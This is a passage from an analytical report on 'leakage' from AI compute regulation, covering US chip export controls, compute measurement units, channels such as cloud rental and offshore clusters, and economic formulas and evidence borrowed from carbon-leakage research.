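# Leakage from AI compute rules that cover only some channels

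## AI computing power, the rules on it and the channels they miss

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Several governments now regulate it. The best-known rules are the limits that the United States has placed since October 2022 on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such rules usually cover only some channels, meaning routes by which a buyer gets compute. A limit on chip shipments, for instance, may not stop a customer from renting the same chips over the internet. Leakage is the increase that a rule causes in the regulated activity outside its coverage. It largely determines what a partial rule achieves, since a fall in the compute obtained through one channel may only mean that buyers have moved to another.

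### Chips, clusters and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most widely used AI chips, including the H100 and the newer H200. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese maker.

Developers use these chips to train models and to run them. In training, they feed large quantities of data through a model while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. Answering a user with the finished model takes far less compute than training it, but the total adds up when there are many users. The weights are the valuable product of training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, made this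 point in its rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), noting that a model's design and code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while new weights may be much harder to produce.

Training a leading model takes a cluster, a large number of chips connected by a fast network and working on one job. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled public data on about 500 clusters. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion, and it drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The performance of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that pace has held, the leading cluster of December 2026 has about five times the performance Colossus had in March 2025.

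Many developers own few chips and rent instead. A cloud provider builds the data centres, and its customers can log in from anywhere. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a data release from the research group Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all but Meta are major cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from such providers. Renting is therefore normal, and a regulator cannot treat it as suspicious in itself.

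With rental, the owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre and the user of the compute can also be different parties, and none of them need be in the country where the chips are. A cluster in Malaysia could belong to a Singaporean investor, have an American operator and serve a developer in Beijing. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment value.

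The published figures for China vary for the same reason. Pilz and colleagues put its share of AI supercomputer performance at 15%, against about 75% for the United States. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity and sorts systems by location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. Neither figure measures how much compute Chinese developers use, which would be the most useful number for judging the export controls.

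### Why governments regulate compute

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which are all hard for governments to control. Algorithms and data can cross a border as a file. Compute is easier to regulate for three reasons. It can be counted, because chips are physical objects with known specifications and large clusters take a great deal of money and electricity. Sellers can deny people compute by not supplying them with chips. Few companies supply it, so a government can regulate it through them.

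Remote access weakens the first two properties. The chips in a rented cluster can still be counted, but counting them does not identify the customer. Excluding a customer then depends on the provider knowing who is behind an account, and the provider may have little reason to look closely.

The stated purpose of the US controls is national security. When BIS expanded them in 2023, it cited the use of advanced AI in designing weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and surveillance. The 2025 framework added the concern that non-experts might use a model trained on chemical or biological data to produce weapons. These two concerns call for rather different rules, as explained below.

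### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Chips differ a good deal in power, so a count of chips is a poor measure of compute. The report uses two units. One is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed when multiplying 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

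Total processing performance (TPP) is the unit in US export rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in this way:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Multiplying by the bit length adjusts for precision, so a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest tier of the US controls.

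Nvidia rates the H100 at just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one H100e is about 15,800 TPP. TPP can be added up across a data centre, so the 12 million TPP threshold in the newest US rule comes to roughly 760 H100s.

Both units measure a chip's theoretical peak performance. Neither includes memory or the speed of the links between chips, which matter a great deal in practice. Epoch AI cautions in its figures for Huawei that the chips' rated speed may not match their real-world performance. Using TPP alone also leaves a loophole, because a buyer could get the same total from a larger number of smaller chips. To close it, BIS added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest tier if its density is 5.92 or more.

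### Denial rules and oversight rules

A denial rule bars certain users from getting compute. The main example is the US export controls, under which BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). China is the most important member of that group here, and "China" below refers to the whole group. Leakage from a denial rule is the extra compute that denied users get through other channels because the rule shut them out of the first one, and its natural unit is H100e.

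An oversight rule lets everyone keep their compute but attaches duties to its use, such as testing a model, reporting on it or protecting its weights from theft. The duties apply to training runs above a certain size, or to the companies that carry them out, as in the European Union's AI Act. Under such a rule, leakage means risky work continues without oversight, for example because a developer trains the same model in a country without the rule.

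Renting a cluster abroad can defeat one kind of rule but not another. If a developer barred from using the computing power does this, the denial rule has leaked. If a European company under an oversight rule does it, the rule still applies as long as its duties follow the company, but not if they cover only data centres in Europe.

The same percentage of leakage also matters differently for denial rules and oversight rules. A denial rule that loses a third of its effect still leaves its targets with less compute than they would have had, so they can train only fewer or smaller models. An oversight rule might cover nine in ten large training runs and still miss the one that produces a dangerous model. It might even do harm if developers move to avoid it and end up somewhere with weaker security than before.

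Some rules belong to both kinds. Under the 2025 framework, officials were to judge licence applications partly by the security requirements that the recipient agreed to, which makes permission to buy chips a means of oversight.

### Leakage, arbitrage and circumvention

Suppose a town starts charging for parking in its centre, and 100 fewer cars a day park there. Sixty of those drivers now park on the free streets just outside the boundary, and the other 40 take the bus. Leakage is 60 cars a day. The leakage rate is the increase outside the rule's coverage divided by the reduction inside it, which here is 60%. If a new cinema brings another 30 cars to the same streets, they do not count as leakage, because the charge did not cause them to park there.

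The sixty drivers are practising regulatory arbitrage, which means lawfully moving an activity to where a rule does not apply. A driver who parks in the centre on a permit borrowed from a neighbour is practising circumvention, which means unlawfully getting round a rule that does apply. Circumvention is harder to measure, because the town's records show one fewer paying car even though the car is still there. More wardens would catch the borrowed permit, but only a new boundary would bring the sixty under the rule.

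Economists have long studied how polluting production shifts towards places with weaker rules, which they call the pollution haven effect. The equivalent for compute would be data centres that companies build in third countries because of the controls. Cheap land and power also attract data centres, so their growth in a given country is not proof of leakage.

Nvidia's H20 is a clear case of arbitrage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes it as a downgraded chip designed specifically to comply with the export thresholds. Smuggling is a clear case of circumvention, but remote access is harder to classify. BIS presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about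 the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". If those arrangements were lawful at the time, they were arbitrage. The compute reached the same users in either case, so the dispute affects who is liable but not the size of the leak.

### A map of the channels

The table lists the main ways a buyer can get compute or benefit from it. The last column covers the case of a company headquartered in China that wants to use US-controlled chips.

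| Channel | What happens | Who can stop it | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The chip maker or its distributor sells to the buyer | The chip maker; BIS, through licences | Only with a licence |
| Indirect procurement | A reseller, subsidiary, front company or contract manufacturer gets the chips | Distributors, server makers, chip factories, customs officers in transit countries | Not without a licence; the 2022 rule left a gap for foreign subsidiaries, which BIS closed in November 2023 |
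| Cloud rental and resale | The buyer uses the chips over a network, sometimes through a middleman | The cloud provider and any reseller | Disputed for the past; since November 2026 large volumes need a licence |
| Offshore cluster | A data centre in a third country is built for the buyer or reserves its chips for them | The owner, the host government, the chip exporter | As for cloud rental |
| Home-made chips | Domestic companies design and make the chips | The buyer's own government; foreign makers of chipmaking machines | Yes, though the US restricts the machines |
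| Use of a model trained elsewhere | The buyer downloads published weights or pays for access to a running model | The model's developer | Generally yes, within the developer's terms |

Chinese-made chips count as leakage only to the extent that the controls increased their output, because China would have built a chip industry anyway. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. It attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports, so Huawei's lead alone is weak evidence of how many extra chips it made.

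The final row differs a little from the others, because the buyer gets the product of someone else's compute. It still matters to a denial rule meant to keep a capability from certain actors, since anyone who can download a strong model avoids the cost of training it and needs chips only to run it.

### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS has changed the controls repeatedly, and several of the changes were responses to channels that an earlier version had missed.

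- October 2022: BIS required licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment.
- November 2023: New rules took effect with the TPP thresholds, more countries and an ultimate-parent test, which applies the licence requirement according to where a customer's top owning company has its headquarters.
- October 2024: BIS opened a streamlined authorisation, with security conditions, for data centres abroad.
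- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- April 2025: The US government tightened its controls on the H20, and official Nvidia exports to China paused.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists.
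- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and weaker chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: BIS confirmed that the ultimate-parent test still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported.
- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought in licences for chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

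The 2023 changes followed reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The ultimate-parent test covered purchases through subsidiaries. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on the data centres but took three years to make a rule about them. Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence, so almost all the evidence on rented compute so far comes from when that channel was open.

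## How to define and calculate a leakage rate

Climate economists worked out most of the method for calculating a leakage rate, because carbon rules also tend to stop at a border. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage by the same ratio as in the parking example, with CO2 emissions in place of cars. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, writes it in symbols:

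L = ΔE_O / (−ΔE_I)

ΔE_O is the change in emissions among producers outside the rule, and ΔE_I is the change among those inside it. The minus sign turns the fall in emissions inside the rule into a positive number. The same ratio works for compute, measured in H100e instead of tonnes of CO2. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what to count and estimating what would have happened without the rule.

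### The calculation in four steps

1. Name the regulated quantity. For a denial rule such as the US export controls, this is the compute available to the denied users on a stated date, in H100e. World compute would be the wrong choice, because the controls mainly change who gets the chips. For an oversight rule, the quantity might be the number of large training runs that nobody oversees.
2. Estimate a baseline, meaning what each channel would have supplied on that date without the rule.
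3. Subtract the baseline from what actually happened, separately for covered and uncovered channels.
4. Divide the rise in the uncovered channels by the fall in the covered ones.

Suppose a rule restricts direct chip sales to one country but leaves rental open. The figures below are invented, in thousands of H100e.

| | Covered channels | Uncovered channels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the rule | 500 | 100 | 600 |
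| Today, with the rule | 400 | 360 | 760 |
| Today, estimated without the rule | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The rule has reduced compute from covered channels by 400,000 H100e (from 800,000 to 400,000) and increased compute from uncovered channels by 160,000 H100e (from 200,000 to 360,000). The leakage rate is 160,000/400,000, or 40%. The country's developers have 240,000 H100e less than they would have had without the rule, although they have more than before it.

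Comparing today with the year before would show a fall of only 100 and a rise of 260, for a leakage rate of 260%. This wrongly counts growth that would have happened anyway. *Carbon leakage*, a note by the Brussels research centre CEESE, finds the same weakness in the usual climate definition, since emissions outside the regulated countries can rise for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) avoids this problem by defining leakage as a change that the policy causes.

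Another error is to read a channel's share as a leakage rate. Uncovered channels supply 360 of the 760, or 47%, which happens to be close to the true rate here, but a share doesn't measure the change the rule caused. Developers might rent half their compute abroad with no leakage if they would have rented the same amount without the rule.

The leakage rate also depends on the unit. If the extra 160,000 H100e came from 400,000 weaker chips, each 0.4 times as fast as an H100, counting chips would give a leakage rate of 100%. Forestry has a similar problem. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* describes the widely used measures based on timber harvests as poor proxies for carbon leakage. For compute, duration matters too, because a purchased chip works for years while a rental may last a month. Renting 12,000 H100s for one month provides only as much compute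 as running 1,000 for a year.

### Baselines and where to look

Nobody can observe the bottom row of the table. The Ivey Energy Centre, a Canadian research group, writes of fossil fuels that measuring leakage means estimating a counterfactual state of the world. The leakage rate is sensitive to that estimate. In the example, it is 40% if the uncovered channels would have supplied 200,000 H100e without the rule, 28% if they would have supplied 250,000, and 53% if they would have supplied 150,000.

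To estimate what would have happened without the rule, an analyst can extend the trend from before it, compare the regulated buyers with similar buyers whom the rule does not affect, or build a model of the market. All three methods are hard to apply to the US chip controls. The first controls came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, so extending the earlier trend gives too low a baseline. Comparison countries are hard to find because chips or data centres may have moved to them as a result of the controls. Buyers who expect a rule may also stockpile, which inflates sales just before it and depresses them just after.

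A baseline must also state which other rules stay in force. For the November 2026 rule on remote access, the natural baseline is a world in which the export controls continue and renting stays unrestricted. Comparing the same rental figures with a world without any controls would give a different result, because it would measure the combined effect of the export controls and the remote access rule.

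The analyst then has to decide how far beyond the covered area to look. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch carbon price on power generation. If the price cuts Dutch emissions by one tonne, but foreign power stations emit one tonne more to supply extra electricity to the Netherlands, leakage is 100%. An analyst who used only Dutch data would count the whole tonne as a reduction.

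*Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs* (Murray, McCarl and Lee, 2004) cites an earlier econometric study of logging in the United States. In the early 1990s, the US government cut logging on federal land in the West by about 2.1 billion board feet a year. The study estimated that private owners in the same region offset 43% of this reduction by logging more. The leakage rate rose to 58% when the rest of the continental United States was included, and to 84% when Canada was included as well.

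### A formula from supply and demand

Before a rule takes effect there is nothing to measure, but a regulator can forecast leakage from how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. "Price" here covers everything a buyer gives up to get compute, including delay and legal risk. Three quantities are needed:

- s is the uncovered channels' share of supply before the rule.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of that uncovered supply, the percentage by which it grows when the price rises by 1%.
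- ε (epsilon) is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers cut their use when the price rises by 1%.

Let Q be the total that the regulated buyers use before the rule, and suppose that the rule removes a small quantity q from the covered channels. The shortage raises the price by some fraction x. Uncovered sellers respond by supplying s·η·x·Q more, and buyers respond by using ε·x·Q less. The price stops rising when these two responses together fill the gap:

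q = s·η·x·Q + ε·x·Q

Leakage is the extra uncovered supply divided by q. Both x and Q cancel, which leaves

L = s·η / (s·η + ε)

With s = 0.2, η = 2 and ε = 0.6, the rate is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. Halving s to 0.1 gives 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

Murray and colleagues published an equivalent formula for forests that uses the ratio of protected to unprotected timber in place of s. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derived a version for oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, in which each source of supply counts in proportion to its share. Several uncovered channels can therefore be handled by adding up s·η for each of them. If resale and rental each contribute 0.2 to the total of 0.4, each accounts for 20 percentage points of the 40% leakage. If the regulator closes resale, leakage falls to 25% rather than 20%, because some of the buyers who lose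 resale turn to rental.

The formula gives a leakage rate of 100% only if buyers do not respond to price at all or if uncovered supply is unlimited at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. The second needs more thought for compute, because the denied buyers may be a small part of a large market. Murray and colleagues analyze the reverse case, in which a small country stops exporting timber. With a world demand elasticity of 1, a supply elasticity of 1 and a 1% market share, that country faces a demand elasticity of 200, since other exporters can replace its timber with little effect on the price. Similarly, a small group of denied developers could rent far more compute by slightly outbidding other customers, even if the world's cloud capacity stayed fixed. The formula's η should therefore be the elasticity of supply to those developers, which can be much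 higher than the elasticity of chip production.

### Assumptions and a discount for inferior compute

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes, but a complete ban on the covered channels is a large change. If supply and demand are linear, leakage in the example is still 40%. If the elasticities instead stay constant as the price rises, the price goes up by 86% and leakage reaches 61%. Nobody knows the true shape of the supply and demand curves so far from current prices, so 40% is a rough figure for a strict rule.

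It also fails for a channel that was empty before the rule. Hardly anyone smuggles a product they can buy legally, so s is close to zero and the formula wrongly predicts almost no leakage. The remedy is to replace s·η with k, the extra uncovered supply that a 1% price rise would bring in, as a percentage of the whole market. Then L = k/(k + ε), which works for channels of any starting size.

Murray and colleagues tested their formula on the western logging case. It predicted 87% leakage, close to the 84% from the econometric study. But they took the elasticities from that same study, so the test shows that the short formula can stand in for a more detailed model, not that the model was right.

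A further assumption is that uncovered compute is a perfect substitute for the covered kind. In practice a provider can cut off a rented cluster, and home-made chips may run existing software poorly. Murray and colleagues handle imperfect substitutes with a parameter γ (gamma), the number of units by which demand for the uncovered product rises when the rule removes one covered unit. At 1 the two are perfect substitutes, and at 0 they are separate markets. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

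L = γ·s·η / (s·η + ε·[s + γ·(1 − s)])

With γ = 0.5, the 40% leakage rate in the example falls to 26%. It falls by less than half because the uncovered market now has fewer buyers for a higher price to drive away.

Buyers may also get less useful work from each leaked unit. If an H100e of uncovered compute does three-quarters as much useful work as an H100e of covered compute, the regulator should multiply the leakage rate by 0.75, which lowers it from 26% to 20%. This adjustment applies only if useful work is the regulated quantity. A regulator that counts peak speed in H100e should leave out the multiplier and report the difference in quality separately.

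### Short-run and long-run rates

Prest and colleagues describe short-run elasticities as responses within a few months, and note that estimates for oil are often indistinguishable from zero. Long-run elasticities are larger, but leakage depends on the balance between the supply and demand elasticities, so it can rise or fall over time. With s = 0.2, a short-run η of 0.5 and ε of 0.3 give 25%, and the long-run values used above give 40%. But if developers eventually learned to manage with much less compute, so that ε reached 2, leakage would fall to 17%.

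For oil, Prest and colleagues recommend long-run values, partly because traders can store oil and sell it later. That reason doesn't apply to compute, because nobody can save an unused hour on a chip. The right period for compute depends on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to hold a rival back for two years needs a two-year leakage rate. That rate depends heavily on how much existing data-centre capacity can switch to other customers, because new data centres take time to build.

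### Rates above 100% and below zero

The supply-and-demand formula cannot give a leakage rate above 100%, because the price rise that draws in uncovered supply also puts off some buyers. The rate could exceed 100% if activity outside the rule does more harm per unit, or if there are economies of scale. *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) modelled energy-intensive industries with a few large producers whose costs fall as they grow, and found leakage as high as 130%, meaning that the climate policy raises global emissions. The IPCC thought such outcomes unlikely in practice, because governments usually exempt or protect the industries most likely to move, and 130% is far above the estimates in later reviews.

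For compute, economies of scale matter most in domestically made chips. If the controls gave Chinese chipmakers enough orders to lower their costs, their extra output could eventually exceed the imports China lost. This possibility is a reason to track the long-run leakage rate, but it is not a forecast, because it would take a long time and require chipmaking machines that the United States also restricts.

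Leakage is negative when a rule also reduces the activity outside its coverage. In one of the simulations by Murray and colleagues, protecting forests in the US Corn Belt produced leakage of −4.4%. They suggest that higher timber prices may have led other landowners to invest in their forests, though they warn against reading much into one small estimate. Chen and colleagues point to the spread of clean technology from regulated to unregulated regions. An oversight rule could produce negative leakage if developers abroad adopted the safety tests that covered companies had paid to develop. A denial rule might also produce it if cloud providers turned away more customers than the law required.

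Economists have also proposed that a carbon tax could draw capital and labour into the taxed region and so shrink polluting output elsewhere. Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*, tested this idea with a model of the US economy and a $30 carbon tax in the western states. Net leakage was positive in nearly every run. It turned negative only when the supply of fossil fuel was close to perfectly elastic, and the models economists use assume elasticities of about 1 or less. A forecast that includes negative leakage therefore needs specific evidence for it.

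### When partial coverage does worse than none

The market described so far has many sellers, but a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute. Meredith Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2007, published in a journal in 2009) studies an industry with few firms, only some of which have to pay for their pollution. The firms sell an identical product, and each chooses its output based on what its rivals produce. They differ in their costs and in how much they pollute per unit of output. The charge makes the regulated firms cut output, the price rises, and the exempt firms produce more.

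Fowlie's equations become quite simple if all the regulated firms pollute at one rate, e₁, and all the exempt firms at another, e₀. With N₀ exempt firms, the leakage rate is

L = [N₀ / (N₀ + 1)] × (e₀ / e₁)

Leakage rises with the number of exempt firms. If the two groups are equally dirty, one exempt firm gives 50% leakage and four give 80%. Partial regulation does worse than none once leakage passes 100%, which happens when a single exempt firm is more than twice as dirty as the regulated firms, or when four exempt firms are more than 25% dirtier.

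A uniform rule can also do worse than a partial one. The table shows the model's results for two firms, a clean one that emits 1 unit of pollution per unit of output and a dirty one that emits 3. The model sets both the pollution charge and the slope of the demand curve to 1.

| Who pays the charge | Change in clean firm's output | Change in dirty firm's output | Change in total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
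| Only the clean firm | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Both firms | +0.33 | −1.67 | −4.67 |
| Only the dirty firm | +1.00 | −2.00 | −5.00 |

Charging the dirty firm alone reduces pollution the most, though by a small margin, because extending the charge to the clean firm raises its costs and shifts some of its sales back to the dirty one. This result holds only if the dirty firm is much dirtier. With one firm on each side, it has to pollute at more than twice the clean firm's rate. Fowlie also shows that a partial rule can be better for society as a whole when the exempt firms are the lower-cost producers, because firms with market power already hold back output and the rule shifts sales to the more efficient ones.

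Fowlie found neither reversal when simulating a carbon cap on electricity in California that exempted generators in other states. The partial rule cut emissions by about 3%, compared with 9–10% under full coverage, and leakage cancelled 62–65% of the reductions at regulated plants. Each tonne avoided cost almost three times as much as under full coverage, or more than twice as much in Fowlie's 2008 revision.

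Fowlie also found that leakage increases when firms can sell their output in advance. For two firms that pollute equally, one of them exempt, her equations give a leakage rate of 67% instead of 50%. This could apply to cloud providers, which commonly sell reserved capacity in advance.

For an oversight rule, the risk from training a powerful model corresponds to pollution, and a developer with weak security or little testing corresponds to a dirty firm. The match is imperfect because firms in Fowlie's model can cut pollution only by producing less. Ritz considers that too restrictive as a general assumption and lets regulated firms pollute less per unit of output. This suits oversight rules better, since they aim mainly to make training safer rather than to reduce it.

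Suppose an oversight rule leads covered developers to make each unit of training 20% less risky and to do 5% less of it, and 60% of the lost training moves to developers outside the rule. Risk from covered developers falls by 24%. If the outside developers are as careful as the covered ones were before the rule, risk outside rises by 3% of the covered developers' original risk. The leakage rate in terms of risk is then 3/24, or 12.5%, although 60% of the displaced compute leaked. If training outside is three times as risky per unit as covered training was before the rule, the rate is 37.5%. It would have to be eight times as risky to cancel the reduction inside.

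## What studies of carbon leakage and pollution havens have measured

Economists have studied carbon leakage for more than twenty years, forecasting it before a policy starts and measuring it afterwards. The forecasts are mostly higher than the measurements. The reasons for this gap matter when applying the figures to a compute rule, because several of the things that kept measured leakage low for carbon are absent for compute.

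In February 2026, Chen and colleagues reviewed studies of carbon leakage from emissions trading schemes. In these schemes, a government caps total emissions and each firm needs an allowance for every tonne it emits. Firms can buy and sell the allowances, so emitting carbon has a price. The team found 79 relevant studies and excluded 15 because the way they measured leakage carried too high a risk of bias. Of the remaining studies, 41 were ex-ante, meaning they forecast leakage with a model, and 23 were ex-post, meaning they measured it after a scheme had started. Most concern the European Union, the United States or China.

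### What the models forecast

Twenty-five of the ex-ante studies gave comparable leakage rates, ranging from −8% to 90% with a mean of 27%. Chen and colleagues warn against applying that mean to any particular scheme. They found the spread more informative, and ran a regression on 217 estimates to see which features were associated with high or low rates.

The forecast leakage rate was about 4.7 points lower for every extra ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered. Forecasts that included a measure against leakage, either a border adjustment or a subsidy tied to output, were about 9 points lower than those without one. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 points lower than models of a single sector or fuel market.

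The coverage figure is an average, and a lot depends on which country joins. In one modelling study, by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through trade competition was 28% when the EU cut emissions alone and 3% when China joined. China emits roughly 30% of the world's CO2, so the regression would predict a fall of about 14 points, compared with 25 in the study. The larger fall makes sense if most of the displaced production would have gone to China.

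The carbon price had little effect on leakage, and higher prices unexpectedly went with slightly lower leakage. This is partly because, in most whole-economy models, the researcher sets an emissions target and the model calculates the price, so the price also reflects coverage and border measures. When Chen and colleagues kept only the other models, where the researcher usually sets the price directly, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

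An earlier meta-analysis, Branger and Quirion's *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2013), found a much lower average. It pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies dated 2004 to 2012. Without border adjustment, the mean leakage rate was 14% and most estimates lay between 5% and 25%. The choice of studies probably explains much of the gap. Branger and Quirion kept only studies that also modelled a border adjustment, and most of these used whole-economy models. Chen and colleagues included more models of energy markets and carbon-intensive industries, where leakage tends to be high. The two reviews also reached different conclusions about the effect of model type, since Branger and Quirion found higher rates in whole-economy models. Given these differences, neither mean is a safe default for a new rule.

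### What happened after the schemes started

Chen and colleagues sorted the ex-post studies by the route that leakage might take and pooled the results for each.

| Route | Evidence | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
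| Transfers between plants of the same firm | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

These figures are roughly proportional changes in activity outside the scheme, not leakage rates, so 0.22 means that power plants outside the regulated states generated about 22% more. The investment studies use different measures, including the number of foreign subsidiaries, so 1.07 is good evidence of the effect's direction but little evidence of its size.

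Only the investment interval excludes zero. The electricity result is still suggestive, and it is clearer when coal plants are separated from other plants. Coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose by about 5%, with an interval of 0% to 9%. Other generation, mainly gas, rose by about 39%, with an interval of −5% to 83%. Much of this evidence comes from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap on power-plant emissions in the north-eastern United States. Suppliers there imported more electricity from gas plants in neighbouring states. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so emissions outside the regulated states rose by less than they would have if all the extra electricity had come from coal.

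The average for transfers within firms combines opposite results. In China's regional pilot schemes, regulated firms shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. In the Japanese schemes in Tokyo and Saitama, companies cut emissions at both covered and uncovered facilities.

Few researchers have measured an actual leakage rate. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) does so for manufacturing by linking cuts in domestic emissions to changes in emissions abroad, for each sector in each country. The median rate was about 3% but the average was 14%, because leakage was slight in most cases and very large in some. The highest rates were in small open economies and in emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals.

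Some leakage through trade may also be short-lived or hard to detect. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, found that carbon-intensive imports from large emerging economies temporarily grew faster after European carbon policy tightened. Even temporarily faster growth can leave imports permanently higher.

### Firms that already operate abroad

Multinational firms should be the quickest to move emissions, because they already have plants in several countries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied 1,122 of them between 2007 and 2014, including 261 that the EU scheme regulated. The data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that asks listed companies to report their emissions by country or region.

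The researchers compared how the European share of each firm's emissions changed from year to year. If the scheme had pushed emissions out of Europe, that share should have fallen at regulated firms relative to unregulated firms. The estimated differences were under half a percentage point, some positive and some negative, and none was statistically significant. The data ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated firms also cut emissions outside Europe.

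This is fairly strong evidence for the period. The survey was voluntary, but the European emissions that firms reported correlated closely with independently verified figures (0.88). The data start two years after the scheme did, but this probably matters little, because allowances were so plentiful before 2008 that firms had hardly any reason to move. A larger limitation is that the study covers only shifts within a firm. If a European steelmaker lost customers to a foreign rival, the study would not count the rival's extra emissions.

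Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, reached a different conclusion. They followed almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals from 2010 to 2019. Few of these sites publish their emissions, so the researchers used estimates for the area around each one. They estimated each parent company's exposure to European carbon prices from where its European assets were before the study period. In 2019 the effective price, which combines the EU scheme with national carbon taxes, was about €3 a tonne in Luxembourg and €55 in Sweden.

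A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's exposure to these prices raised emissions around its African subsidiaries by more than 2%. In a simpler comparison, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries rose about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones after France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. The effect was stronger in African countries with weaker environmental rules. Companies also cut investment in their European home countries while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, which is consistent with a move abroad.

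The African and global results can be reconciled because a noticeable rise in emissions at the destination can offset only a small part of the reduction at home. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company cuts its European emissions by 1 million tonnes and that its African plants emit 500,000 tonnes. A 2% rise in Africa would be 10,000 tonnes, a leakage rate of 1%. Africa is only one possible destination, so this 1% would not measure total leakage.

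Koch and Basse Mama, as described by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that the EU scheme encouraged German multinationals to invest abroad. The effect was concentrated in a small group of firms that need relatively little capital and can therefore relocate more easily. Borghesi, Franco and Marin found that the scheme slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries of Italian firms and had a larger effect on production at foreign subsidiaries, especially in sectors that trade a lot.

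### An industry that did move

The clearest example of a pollution haven effect involves lead, not carbon. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) studied what happened when the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre in January 2009, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants affected by the new limit recycled lead from used batteries.

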